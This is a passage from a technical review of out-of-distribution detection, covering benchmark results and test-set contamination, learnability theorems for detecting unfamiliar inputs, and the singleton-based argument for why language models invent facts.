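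| Detector | Near AUROC | Near FPR@95 | Far AUROC | Far FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 77.2% | 73.2% | 85.2% | 53.6% |
| Energy | 71.8% | 73.4% | 78.5% | 56.7% |
| ViM | 76.9% | 72.7% | 91.2% | 38.4% |
| Normalised Mahalanobis | 79.9% | 64.0% | 92.3% | 34.4% |
| VarRatio | 82.0% | 60.4% | 93.8% | 29.5% |

Even the best of these accepted about 60% of the near pictures as familiar. The AUROC of the energy score also varied widely between networks, from 52.5% to 90.4%, which the averages don't show. The order of two detectors reversed on CIFAR-100, where the highest softmax probability had an AUROC of 78.1% for near pictures and the normalised Mahalanobis distance had only 75.4%.

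### Known objects among the unknown pictures

This kind of benchmark is flawed when a supposedly unfamiliar picture shows a known object. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected 400 random pictures from each of the test sets commonly used with ImageNet-1k. Excluding unclear cases, they found objects from the 1,000 known classes in 59.5% of the pictures from Places, 57.0% from Species and 41.6% from SSB-hard, but only 2.5% of the iNaturalist plant pictures.

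Some of these errors came from the lists of categories. Places contains "hayfield", for example, although "hay" is an ImageNet class. Others appeared only in individual pictures. The category "striped" in Textures is not an ImageNet class, but many of its pictures show zebras, and "zebra" is an ImageNet class.

This contamination can make a perfect detector look poor. Suppose a detector rejects every truly unfamiliar picture in Species and accepts 95% of those with known objects. Its measured FPR@95 would be 0.57 × 95%, or 54%. A detector could get a lower figure only by rejecting more of the pictures it should accept.

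Better networks can therefore score lower than worse ones. One test picture shows a flying fox hanging near some oranges. ImageNet has a class for oranges but not for flying foxes. A strong network recognised the oranges with high confidence, and the benchmark counted this as an error. A weaker network guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and got credit for rejecting the picture.

To build NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues checked every picture themselves and removed any in which a known object was even partly visible. They also researched borderline categories. They excluded Sumatran orangutans because the ImageNet class "orangutan" could include them, even though its scientific name covers only the Bornean species, and kept northern elephant seals because they don't belong to the ImageNet class "sea lion". The final dataset has 5,879 pictures in 64 categories. Many of the 11 detection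 methods tested on it had difficulty improving consistently on the highest softmax probability.

They also made synthetic images like those a camera failure might produce. Surprisingly many detectors did poorly on these, particularly ones that worked well on natural photographs.

*OpenOOD v1.5* includes NINCO, but it also includes SSB-hard and Textures, which contain many known objects. Rozumnyi and colleagues measured the effect on EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight supervised networks they tested. They compared 11 full test sets with the small samples that Bitterwolf and colleagues had cleaned, using the best of 21 detectors each time. On the cleaned samples, FPR@95 fell from 33.1% to 24.0% for SSB-hard and from 21.2% to 9.7% for Textures. The average fell from 22.6% to 12.2%, so about half of the apparent errors disappeared with the contaminated pictures.

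### When detectors respond to style

Even when a test set contains no known objects, a detector can score well on it without detecting the new categories. If the unfamiliar pictures come from a different website than the familiar ones, they may differ in framing, lighting or resolution, and the detector may respond to those differences.

For *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) took new categories from the larger collection that also supplied the 1,000 known ones. They left out broader and narrower versions of known categories, and spent 20 hours choosing ones that people could tell apart from the known ones. They rejected "viola" because labellers confuse violas with violins. The final set has 31,807 pictures in 637 categories, ranging from fried eggs to capacitors. It contains no living things, because everyday terms such as "herbivore" fit badly into the hierarchy they used,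 so it cannot test whether a detector would tell a jaguar from a leopard.

They compared this set with ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in other styles. They used a separate network to measure how far each picture was from the nearest ImageNet picture, so that they could compare new categories and new styles at similar distances. Newer detectors such as energy, ViM and ReAct responded more strongly to the new styles than to the new categories. Zooming in on a picture of an ostrich did not change the classifier's answer, but ViM and ReAct ranked the zoomed picture much lower in familiarity. Detectors responded strongly to changes of style even when the network was untrained and had learned no categories.

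Newer methods were only slightly better at finding new categories than the highest softmax probability in a comparison of nine detectors across 13 networks. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky attribute the gains on earlier benchmarks to how these methods treat familiar pictures that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose a network trained to recognise leopards labels one "lion" with a probability of 50%. A softmax detector may flag the picture because the confidence is low, which counts as a false alarm in a test for new categories. A detector that accepts the leopard gets a better score without recognising any more new animals, but it is less useful to someone who wants to catch the classifier's mistakes.

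The opposite test requires detectors to tolerate changes of style. In the full-spectrum setting of *OpenOOD v1.5*, the familiar data also include damaged pictures, pictures in other styles and newly collected ones, and a detector must accept all of these while still rejecting new categories. *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) uses three such collections for ImageNet. The full-spectrum setting was a significant challenge for every approach that *OpenOOD v1.5* tested, although training on altered copies of the familiar pictures helped in both this setting and the standard one.

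### Unfamiliar pictures inside ImageNet itself

In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues released results for a test set of mislabelled ImageNet validation pictures that show things belonging to none of the dataset's 1,000 classes. One picture labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish. These pictures were collected in the same way as pictures of the known classes, so a detector cannot rely on a difference in source.

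An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 validation pictures and left 2,597 without a class. Its annotators had marked 474 of these as showing no ImageNet class and the other 2,123 as uncertain. Rozumnyi and colleagues had two people examine each picture independently, with the help of five kinds of evidence:

- a description by the language model GPT-5.4
- reverse image searches
- the original label
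- the known classes that an image-text model ranked closest to the picture
- the known classes that people most often confuse with the original label

If the two annotators disagreed, a third joined them, and they classified the picture only if all three agreed. They accepted 655 pictures as unfamiliar, found known objects in 962 and could not decide on the other 980. Even among the 474 pictures that the earlier annotators had placed outside ImageNet, 197 contained a known object.

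The resulting set, Fi-ImageNet-1k, covers 522 categories. In 358 of the pictures, the object is a close relative of the class in the original label, such as another breed or a very similar instrument. The jaguar poses the same kind of difficulty for the African classifier.

None of the eight supervised networks did well with any of the 21 detectors. The best combination, DINOv3-7B with a normalised relative Mahalanobis distance, had an FPR@95 of 64.4%. ResNet50, the oldest network, had 80.2% with its best detector. The next table gives results for EVA02-L, using the best detector for each number.

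| Unfamiliar pictures | Checked for known objects? | FPR@95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | No | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| NINCO | Yes | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet-OOD | Yes | 18.8% | 96.2% |
| SSB-hard | No | 33.1% | 92.7% |
| IN1k-OOD | No | 48.2% | 83.3% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Yes | 65.0% | 84.2% |

Fi-ImageNet-1k was the hardest of the 15 sets compared, as measured by FPR@95. IN1k-OOD was slightly harder by AUROC, but contamination accounts for part of its difficulty, and AUROC rose to 91.3% on a cleaned sample.

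Image-text models did better when they could compare each picture with suitable extra words. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight such models. In their version of NegLabel, GPT-5.4 suggested 20 close relatives of each known class, which gave about 19,600 extra names.

| Extra names | FPR@95, SigLIP2-g | FPR@95, mean of eight models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 77.8% |
| Distant words from WordNet | 68.9% | 74.6% |
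| Likely outliers from a language model (EOE) | 64.6% | 70.2% |
| Close relatives of each class | 51.3% | 58.6% |
| Close relatives and WordNet words | 51.2% | 58.8% |
| The correct names | 6.0% | 13.8% |

No usable combination fell below 51%. Nobody could deploy the detector in the last row, because it requires a list of the new categories in advance. But its result shows that the best models can distinguish most of these pictures from the known classes when given the right words, so the missing names are a large part of the problem. The close relatives helped less on other test sets. For the iNaturalist plants, FPR@95 averaged 1.2% with the WordNet words and 40.4% with the close relatives.

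With only 655 pictures, the 95% margin of error on an FPR@95 value is up to 3.9 points. The 0.6-point difference between DINOv3-7B and EVA02-L is about four pictures. Rozumnyi and colleagues also used test-set results to choose the best detector for each network, so the best figures are slightly optimistic. GPT-5.4 may have had an advantage as a source of extra names because it had also helped the annotators identify the pictures.

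The more important limit is that the pictures are unusually difficult. Each one had misled the people who first labelled ImageNet, so the set is a poor guide to how often a detector would accept an ordinary unfamiliar object. The training pictures were labelled by the same process and probably contain similar mistakes. If some of those labelled "electric ray" showed other fish, the network learned to accept those fish as electric rays.

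### Detectors fitted to unfamiliar data

Many detectors have settings that developers choose using unfamiliar examples. Developers usually check such a detector by fitting it on some pictures from an unfamiliar dataset and testing it on others from the same dataset. This catches a detector that has memorised individual pictures, but not one that has learned to recognise the dataset. For example, if all the unfamiliar examples are jaguars, a detector may learn to flag stocky animals that resemble leopards. That detector will pass a test on other pictures of jaguars, but it may fail to flag any tapirs.

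In October 2026 Lee and Kang measured the size of this problem by holding out whole datasets. They fitted one version of each detector on half of the unfamiliar dataset used for testing, and another on halves of all the other unfamiliar datasets. They then tested both versions on the same remaining pictures. The table gives AUROC averaged over 11 networks for ImageNet and six network designs for CIFAR-100.

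| What they fitted | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, unseen dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| Weights for 13 summary measures | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
| Weights for all features | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |

The widest linear fit (last row) seemed to improve on VarRatio by 9.8 points on ImageNet, but the gain fell to 2.5 points on an unseen dataset. On CIFAR-100 it did worse than the detector with nothing fitted. The difference between seen and unseen datasets is even larger at a fixed threshold. Its FPR@95 rose from 5.0% to 35.3% on ImageNet when the dataset was unseen, and from 26.2% to 79.8% on CIFAR-100.

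Geometry explains the loss. Suppose the average picture in one unfamiliar dataset lies 3 standard deviations from the average familiar picture, and the other unfamiliar datasets lie in a direction 60° away. A linear detector fitted to the first dataset separates it from the familiar data by the full 3 units, for an AUROC of 98.3%. A detector fitted to the others separates it by only 3 × cos 60° = 1.5 units, for an AUROC of 85.6%. In general, the lost separation is

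distance × (1 − cos(angle))

Across 274 combinations of network and input, this formula ranked the measured losses almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.973.

The angle is large when a detector can tell which known class a picture resembles. Lee and Kang showed this by fitting detectors to a picture's distances from all the known classes. One version kept the distances in class order, so it could learn that pictures close to "leopard" were suspicious. The other sorted them from smallest to largest, which hid the classes but kept the same numbers. On ImageNet, the loss was 8.3 points with the class order and 3.1 without it. On CIFAR-100, the losses were 16.8 and 6.8. The number of fitted parameters mattered much less. Increasing it from 13 to about 540,000 with the same 13 inputs added only 1.6 points to the ImageNet loss.

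Tuning a single constant on the validation dataset designated by *OpenOOD v1.5* worked about as well as tuning it on the other test datasets. The constant sets how much weight the variance of the class distances gets relative to the nearest distance. On ImageNet, AUROC was 89.40% when the constant was tuned on the validation dataset and 89.41% when it was tuned on the other test datasets. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 80.74% and 80.73%. Tuning brought little benefit, since VarRatio did about as well with no constant. The validation dataset is also one of the test datasets in both benchmarks, so the check is not completely independent.

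Lee and Kang used only linear detectors and one type of small network, on two benchmarks. The loss shrank as they fitted the detectors on more unfamiliar datasets, and it was still shrinking when they ran out of datasets. A larger and more varied collection might therefore make fitted detectors more useful.

### Unknown objects that never get a score

The tests so far give a detector one whole picture at a time. In object detection, a system must first find each object, draw a box around it and assign a class. Familiarity scores apply only to those boxes, so if a car's vision system draws no box around a camel on the road, a familiarity detector cannot flag it.

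*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) examined the benchmark that most work on this problem had used. In that benchmark, systems are trained on everyday objects or driving scenes and tested on pictures that should contain none of the trained classes, but many of the test pictures did contain them, especially people and dining tables. With one combination of training and test data, a standard system drew no boxes in 59% of the pictures. The published AUROC and FPR@95 values for that combination therefore came from only about 40% of the pictures, and systems were not penalized for missing everything in the rest.

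Montoya and colleagues removed the known objects, added new pictures and sorted the resulting 7,767 pictures into three groups by their similarity to the training data. They used the labelled positions of the unknown objects to count how many the systems found. On average, the systems and detectors together identified about 14% of the unknown objects in the group most similar to the training data. In the least similar group, they identified about 3% when the detectors used the network's outputs, alone or with its features, and about 9% when the detectors used only the features.

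AUROC and FPR@95 showed little of this difference between the groups. Both metrics measure how well a detector separates correct boxes from incorrect ones, and an incorrect box may not contain an unknown object. A system could draw boxes around two of ten camels, give both boxes low familiarity scores, and have a perfect AUROC while missing the other eight camels.

Unknown objects that resemble the training classes are usually harder to detect than very different ones, but this pattern was also partly reversed. Systems trained on cats and dogs often drew boxes around foxes and leopards, though they also mistook more of these animals for known ones. They mostly missed objects that looked very different from anything in training. Lowering the confidence needed to draw a box would give detectors more objects to examine, but also produce more false boxes. These counts are reliable only if every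 unknown object is labelled, because a system gets no credit for correctly finding an unlabelled one.

### What a score predicts in a new setting

A benchmark score can be used to estimate precisely how a detector will do on more pictures of the same kind. Rozumnyi and colleagues drew random samples of 655 pictures from each of the 14 other test sets and recalculated FPR@95. The typical sampling error was 1.4 to 1.8 points, depending on the network, while the spread between test sets was 12.7 to 16.4 points. When a published figure is applied to a new source of pictures, the choice of test set is therefore a much bigger concern than its size.

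There is also no standard way to turn that spread into a margin of error. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that nobody can draw a random sample from all the inputs a system might receive, so they chose NINCO's categories for variety and difficulty. Those categories are not exchangeable with the animals that a relocated camera will photograph.

Comparisons between networks seem to carry over from one test set to another better than the scores themselves. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that ResNet50 had the highest FPR@95 on all 15 test sets and EVA02-L had the lowest on nine. The choice of detector carries over less well. With EVA02-L, seven different detectors were best on at least one test set.

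The familiar pictures can also change, and a published FPR@95 then no longer describes a threshold that accepts 95% of them. A more relevant test for the African classifier would use familiar pictures from the reserve's own cameras and unfamiliar ones from several other continents. Developers fitting a detector could hold out one continent at a time for testing, and planning around the worst score would be safer than planning around the average.

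## Can unfamiliar inputs be recognised without having seen any?

Developers cannot test a detector on every kind of unfamiliar input a system may receive. Learning theorists therefore ask whether a method trained only on familiar data can guarantee good results whatever the unfamiliar data are.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the task as follows. A method gets n labelled examples from the familiar source. It must produce a rule that sorts familiar inputs into their classes and rejects unfamiliar ones. If a share π of later inputs is unfamiliar, the risk of the rule is

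risk = (1 − π) × error rate on familiar inputs + π × share of unfamiliar inputs accepted

The task counts as learnable if the learned rule's average risk approaches that of the best available rule as n grows, even if the best rule still makes mistakes. A single convergence rate must hold for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources considered possible.

The training data contain no unfamiliar inputs, so they give no information about π. The same rule must therefore be nearly the best both when almost all later inputs are familiar and when almost all are unfamiliar. Fang and colleagues show that this is possible only if, for every π,

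lowest combined risk = (1 − π) × lowest risk on familiar inputs + π × lowest risk on unfamiliar inputs

### When familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap

Suppose each input is a single number. Familiar inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and unfamiliar ones from 1 to 3. A detector should accept values below 1 and reject values above 2, but half the inputs of each kind fall between 1 and 2. The table gives the risk of accepting or rejecting every input between 1 and 2.

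| Values from 1 to 2 | 10% of inputs unfamiliar | 90% of inputs unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 5% | 45% |
| Reject | 45% | 5% |

Each rule is the best in one column and 40 points worse than the best in the other. Accepting half of these values at random gives a risk of 25% in both columns, and accepting any other share raises the risk in one of them. More training data would not help, because the familiar inputs are the same in both cases.

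This example violates the condition above. Accepting everything makes no errors on familiar inputs, and rejecting everything makes none on unfamiliar ones, so the condition requires a combined risk of zero, but the lowest possible risk here is 5%. Fang and colleagues prove that the condition fails whenever the two sources overlap and the available rules can handle each source perfectly on its own. They conclude that if every pair of sources is possible, no method can learn the task unless all the rules it can choose from accept the same inputs.

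AUROC does not depend on π, but it has a similar problem. Suppose half of the familiar animals have spotted coats and half have plain ones, and the detector measures only coat pattern. If it ranks plain coats as more familiar, its AUROC is 75% when all unfamiliar animals are spotted and 25% when all are plain. The opposite ranking reverses these figures, and the training data give no basis for choosing between the two rankings.

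A conformal outlier test avoids the problem because it promises only to limit false alarms on familiar inputs.

### Why separate sources are not enough

If the two sources never overlap, a perfect detector exists, but a method may not find it. Suppose familiar values fill the range from 0 to 1 except for a gap one millionth wide, and every unfamiliar input lies in the middle of that gap. Ten thousand familiar examples are about 0.0001 apart on average, which is too far apart to reveal the gap. A detector that accepts the whole range accepts every unfamiliar input, while one that accepts only values within half a millionth of an example rejects about 99% of familiar inputs. A large enough sample would reveal this gap, but another source could have a smaller one.

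Fang and colleagues prove a related result using the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a set of rules is. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. A finite VC dimension guarantees that a method can learn ordinary classification, but it does not guarantee this for OOD detection, even if the sources never overlap. OOD detection is not learnable if the VC dimension is finite, each possible input is rejected by at least one rule, and there is no limit to how many inputs a rule can accept.

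They had also conjectured that a finite VC dimension would be enough if one of the available rules were always perfect. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved this with a set of rules that each accept every value from 0 to 1 except one. The set's VC dimension is only 1, because no rule in it rejects two values.

In *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026), Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues study the closely related problem of learning a category without any examples of what lies outside it. They quote Leslie Valiant, who introduced the standard model of learning that they build on. He wrote in 1984 that it may be reasonable to discuss the distribution of the attributes of elephants, but that we may prefer not to do so for non-elephants.

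A cautious method accepts an input only if every rule consistent with the examples accepts it. If each rule is a range of values, the method accepts everything between the smallest and largest examples. It never accepts a value outside the true range, and it rejects few familiar values once the sample is large. If each rule instead accepts all values but one, the method accepts only the examples, because any other value might be the excluded one.

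Ben-David and colleagues give the exact condition for learning when the method must output one of the allowed rules. The VC dimension must be finite, and every sample must have a short list of consistent rules. Only a small share of the rules on that list may accept any given input that the cautious method would reject. The class of rules that each accept all values but one doesn't meet this condition, because the rules on a finite list together exclude only finitely many values, and they all accept every other value.

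### Assumptions that make learning possible

As with the missing mass, assumptions about the distributions can make the task learnable. Fang and colleagues prove that large enough neural networks can learn the task if the sources do not overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite. With enough data, a method could then memorise the familiar inputs. But there are about 10^1,888 possible greyscale pictures with 784 pixels and 256 shades, so this guarantee has little practical value.

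Another of their results assumes that an equal mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs covers a known region of limited size, with a density that is never very high or very low. Any part of the region without familiar inputs must then contain unfamiliar ones. A method can therefore look for a rule that accepts the training data and as little else as possible. If the set of rules is limited and contains a perfect one, the excess risk with n training examples shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n.

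If only finitely many familiar sources are possible, the task is learnable exactly when, for each source, there is one rule that is nearly the best both on the familiar inputs and on every kind of unfamiliar input that might accompany them.

All these results require one sample size that works for every possible source. Garov and Chaudhuri also consider methods that stop collecting data once they have enough. If unfamiliar inputs always lie farther than a known distance τ from familiar ones, a detector can accept everything within τ of a training example without accepting any unfamiliar input. Its only errors are rejections of familiar inputs, and it can measure their rate on fresh familiar data. It collects examples until that rate is low enough, which takes longer for widely spread sources.

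The table summarises their main results.

| Assumption | Sample size may depend on the source | One sample size for all sources |
|---|---|---|
| The sources do not overlap | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| They are more than a known distance apart | Learnable | Learnable if the familiar inputs have a limited spread |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one changes gradually | Learnable | Learnable if the familiar inputs have a limited spread |
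| They do not overlap, and the familiar region is convex | Not learnable in two or more dimensions | Not learnable in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and the familiar inputs have a density | Learnable | Not learnable in two or more dimensions |

The third row covers some near OOD inputs, a case that Fang and colleagues left open. If the density of unfamiliar inputs is zero at every familiar input and cannot rise quickly, it must also be low nearby. A detector can then safely accept small regions around its training examples, but this requires knowing in advance how fast the density can change.

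If the region of familiar inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the detector can accept everything enclosed by its training examples. This fails if almost all familiar inputs lie exactly on a circle and the rest lie inside it. The lines between examples run through the inside, so a new input on the circle is almost never enclosed. This cannot happen if the familiar inputs have a probability density, because they then almost never fall exactly on the circle.

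Even where learning is possible, it can require an enormous number of examples. If each example covers the points within a distance τ of it, covering a square with sides of 10τ takes at least 32 examples, and covering a ten-dimensional cube with the same sides takes at least 3.9 billion. Networks often have hundreds of features, although real data may occupy only a small part of that space.

### Do detectors measure the right thing?

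Li and colleagues argue that detectors based on ordinary classifiers fail even where good detection is possible, because their scores don't measure the probability that an input comes from a different source from the training data. Scores from the logits measure how uncertain the network is about which known label to choose, and scores from the features measure how unusual those features are.

A network can be uncertain how to label a familiar input. Many ImageNet pictures show objects from several classes, and networks are less certain about these than about other familiar pictures. When Li and colleagues tried to separate these multi-class pictures from the new categories in ImageNet-OOD, detectors based on logits had an AUROC of only about 60%. Conversely, a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

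Unfamiliar inputs can also have ordinary features. The network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks classified 95% of familiar pictures correctly. But when Li and colleagues tried to detect dogs using the Mahalanobis distance between its features, the AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than chance.

To find out how common this problem is, Li and colleagues used four networks trained on ImageNet and three sets of unfamiliar pictures. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, though a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones to train on, and tested it on other pictures from the same sets. On the harder sets, the classifier still could not fully separate the two kinds. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses these features. That claim is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier may separate inputs that a linear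 one cannot.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tested how much irrelevant features hurt detection. They found the directions in which the familiar and unfamiliar features together varied most, and calculated the Mahalanobis distance using only as many of these directions as worked best. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average, so the features contained useful information that the full distance had made harder to detect.

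But which directions were most useful depended on the unfamiliar pictures. The best 32 directions for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that set but made detection much worse for Textures and iNaturalist. A developer who does not know what will arrive cannot choose the directions this way. Lee and Kang found the same difficulty when they held out whole datasets.

Li and colleagues report that detectors based on logits did no better than chance on the "striped" pictures in Textures. This example is weaker than it appears, because many of those pictures show zebras, a known class, so accepting them is often correct.

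### Do the usual remedies help?

Ensembles and Bayesian networks measure uncertainty about which of several possible networks is right. Li and colleagues point out that this uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs do not become rarer. They demonstrated this with a Bayesian last layer that separated aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, it became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its performance approached that of a single ordinary network.

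The experiment kept all the earlier layers fixed, so more data left little room for disagreement. The argument is less conclusive for ensembles of whole networks trained separately, which could agree on every familiar input and still disagree on unfamiliar ones.

Outlier exposure trains a network to be uncertain about a wide range of pictures, which can also make it uncertain about some that it should recognise. In a test with CIFAR-10, the method improved the detection of most new categories, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar categories whose appearance had changed.

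Adding an "unseen" class has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class. It classified bottles and cans as unseen, but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

Larger networks with broader training are better at recognising unfamiliar inputs. With the highest logit as the familiarity score and the usual threshold, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet accepted 80.4% of ImageNet-OOD pictures as familiar, while the largest DINOv2 network, an earlier relative of DINOv3, accepted 44.8%. However, even a linear classifier trained on that DINOv2 network's features for both familiar and unfamiliar pictures had an AUROC below 95%, and the best of six ordinary detectors did worse.

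### How far does the argument reach?

Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining can supply features that the user's classes do not require, as Barkley and colleagues' results with DINOv3 suggest. The small network's lack of dog features is therefore a result of its narrow training.

Some of the benefit may come from pretraining data that already contains the supposedly unfamiliar categories. AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose sharply when the pretraining data included the larger ImageNet collection, from which those categories come.

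Far OOD inputs are another partial exception. The theorems on well-separated sources help explain why detectors often catch them, provided that the sources are also far apart in the network's features. Better features and a better detector can make errors rare, even when the score measures something other than an input's origin. Li and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 with the softmax score accepted 70.3% of iNaturalist pictures. The best detector that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested on a stronger network accepted only 1.2% of plant pictures from iNaturalist.

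Users may also care more about whether an answer is wrong than about where the input came from. *TrustLoRA* (2025) takes this approach, known as failure detection. An infrared picture of a leopard should be accepted if the classifier labels it "leopard" and rejected if the classifier labels it "lion". A picture of a jaguar should always be rejected, because none of the known labels is correct.

Uncertainty about the label is sensible to measure for this purpose, and part of the objection by Li and colleagues no longer applies. But a detector based on confidence will still miss a jaguar that the classifier confidently calls a leopard. The two aims can also favour different methods. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites studies in which methods optimised for OOD detection were generally worse at predicting errors.

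Researchers also disagree about what to do when inputs from a known category look different from the training examples. Li and colleagues say that many users would want a system to handle mild differences, such as those in pictures from a different hospital, instead of rejecting the inputs. But *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some changes make a model's predictions unreliable, and that a detector should flag those inputs even if their category is known. Whether to reject an input depends on how accurate the classifier remains under the change and how serious an error would be.

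### What is impossible and what networks have not learned

Inputs from different categories can be identical. A blurred infrared picture of a spotted flank could look the same whether the animal was a leopard or a jaguar. No system could be trained to tell the two apart from that picture alone, though the camera's location might show which animal it was.

A network trained on pictures of both dogs and cats can tell them apart. The failure with dogs occurred because the features had discarded the difference between the two. In other cases the features retain the difference, but a detector trained only on familiar data has no information about which part of them to use.

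Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, measured this last kind of failure in 19 combinations of network and data. He recorded how each network's internal description of an input changed when he switched off some of the network's components. A linear classifier trained on these changes for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs had an AUROC of 87% to 100%. No detector fitted only to familiar data matched it. For messages from a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, the linear classifier reached 88.2%, while the detectors reached 51% to 60%.

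The gap was often smaller. For four categories of scanned documents, the best detectors reached 86% to 94% and the linear classifier reached 96% to 99%. These figures are averages over repeated training runs, but the study is a preprint by a single independent researcher.

He also traced one apparent failure to the test itself. A detector had an AUROC of 32.6%, far below chance, when memos served as the unfamiliar documents. Memos had been in both the network's training data and the data used to fit the detector, so treating them as familiar was correct. After he removed them and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

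Unlabelled inputs collected after deployment might seem to supply the missing examples. If a camera suddenly produces many pictures with unusual scores, jaguars may have arrived, or more leopards may be passing at night. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that no method can tell such cases apart without labels if the unfamiliar inputs score exactly like the most unusual familiar ones. If the method must keep its false-alarm rate at or below α in both cases, the largest share of unfamiliar inputs it can catch is

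α / (π + α(1 − π))

With a false-alarm limit of 5% and jaguars in 10% of the pictures, a method can catch at most 34% of the jaguars. A method that caught more would exceed the limit if the unusual pictures were all leopards.

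## Do language models and acting agents recognise unfamiliar inputs?

Language models are trained to predict text, and the largest have been trained on much of the written record, so few subjects are completely new to them. An input can still be unfamiliar if its specific topic, or the kind of request, is unlike anything in the training text. It can also be unfamiliar if answering it requires a fact that the text contains once or not at all, such as the birthday of a little-known zoologist.

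An input may also present a situation that a later stage of training didn't cover. In pretraining, developers train a base model to predict text. In post-training, they use far fewer examples to teach it how to answer and what to refuse. For example, a model's pretraining data may include a lot of Swahili while its safety training is entirely in English.

Like the aardvark, the zoologist's birthday comes from the usual source, and a larger sample would probably include it. The gap in safety training is more like the case of the camera moved to Brazil, because more examples of the same kind would not fill it.

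### Why a base model invents facts

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones. A model can learn a rule for telling which of two numbers is larger and apply it to numbers it has never seen, but no rule connects a person's name to a birthday. The Good–Turing estimator therefore indicates how often a model will need an arbitrary fact that was not in its training text.

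*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to question answering, where a model can also say "I don't know". Suppose the training text states people's birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. There is then about a 20% chance that the next birthday question is about someone whose birthday the text never gives. A model that names a date for such a person will be right about once in 365 times. It therefore gets about 0.20 × 364/365, or 19.9%, of all birthday questions wrong, even if it has memorised every birthday in the text.

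The theorem gives a lower limit that holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For the birthdays, E is 364 and N is 100 million, so the limit is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or 0.18 − δ. With only 10,000 examples, the third term would be 0.90 and the theorem would give no useful limit.

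A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. The theorem needs only a weak version of calibration, in which the answers that the model gives a probability above 1/E make up the same share of its output as of the training text. The difference between the two shares is δ. Pretraining tends to remove this difference, because if the shares differed, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions of the text.

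The theorem also assumes that the training text has no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users ask the same mix of questions as the text contains. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when such assumptions fail. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the prediction in controlled simulations and found that the share of invented facts rose roughly linearly with the share of singletons. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved the invented facts.

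The expected rate of invented statements differs between kinds of fact. In Kalai and Vempala's hypothetical example, half of all posts about who ate what for lunch contain a fact that appears only once in the training data, so a calibrated model would invent about half of its statements of this kind. The title of a published article usually appears many times, so the argument does not explain models' well-known tendency to invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store all the titles.

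Scientific facts often fit neither group, because existing knowledge makes some unproven statements more plausible than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, show that under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model has almost no chance of stating a truth that isn't in its training text. They therefore add a set of plausible but unproven statements. If each has a 20% chance of being true, a model that states them makes, on average, one discovery for every four falsehoods. They also trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA. Training sets with more singletons consistently led to more discoveries, so a high singleton rate can also help.

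### What if the model declines to answer?

A deployed model can avoid inventing facts by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could look up answers to a fixed list of questions, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never make an error. In the birthday example, suppose the training text always gives a date, but post-training teaches the model to say "I don't know" about everyone whose birthday it has not seen. The model then makes no errors, δ rises to 0.20, and the lower limit falls below zero. The theorem applies to models that closely imitate their training text, and post-training can make a model imitate that text less closely.

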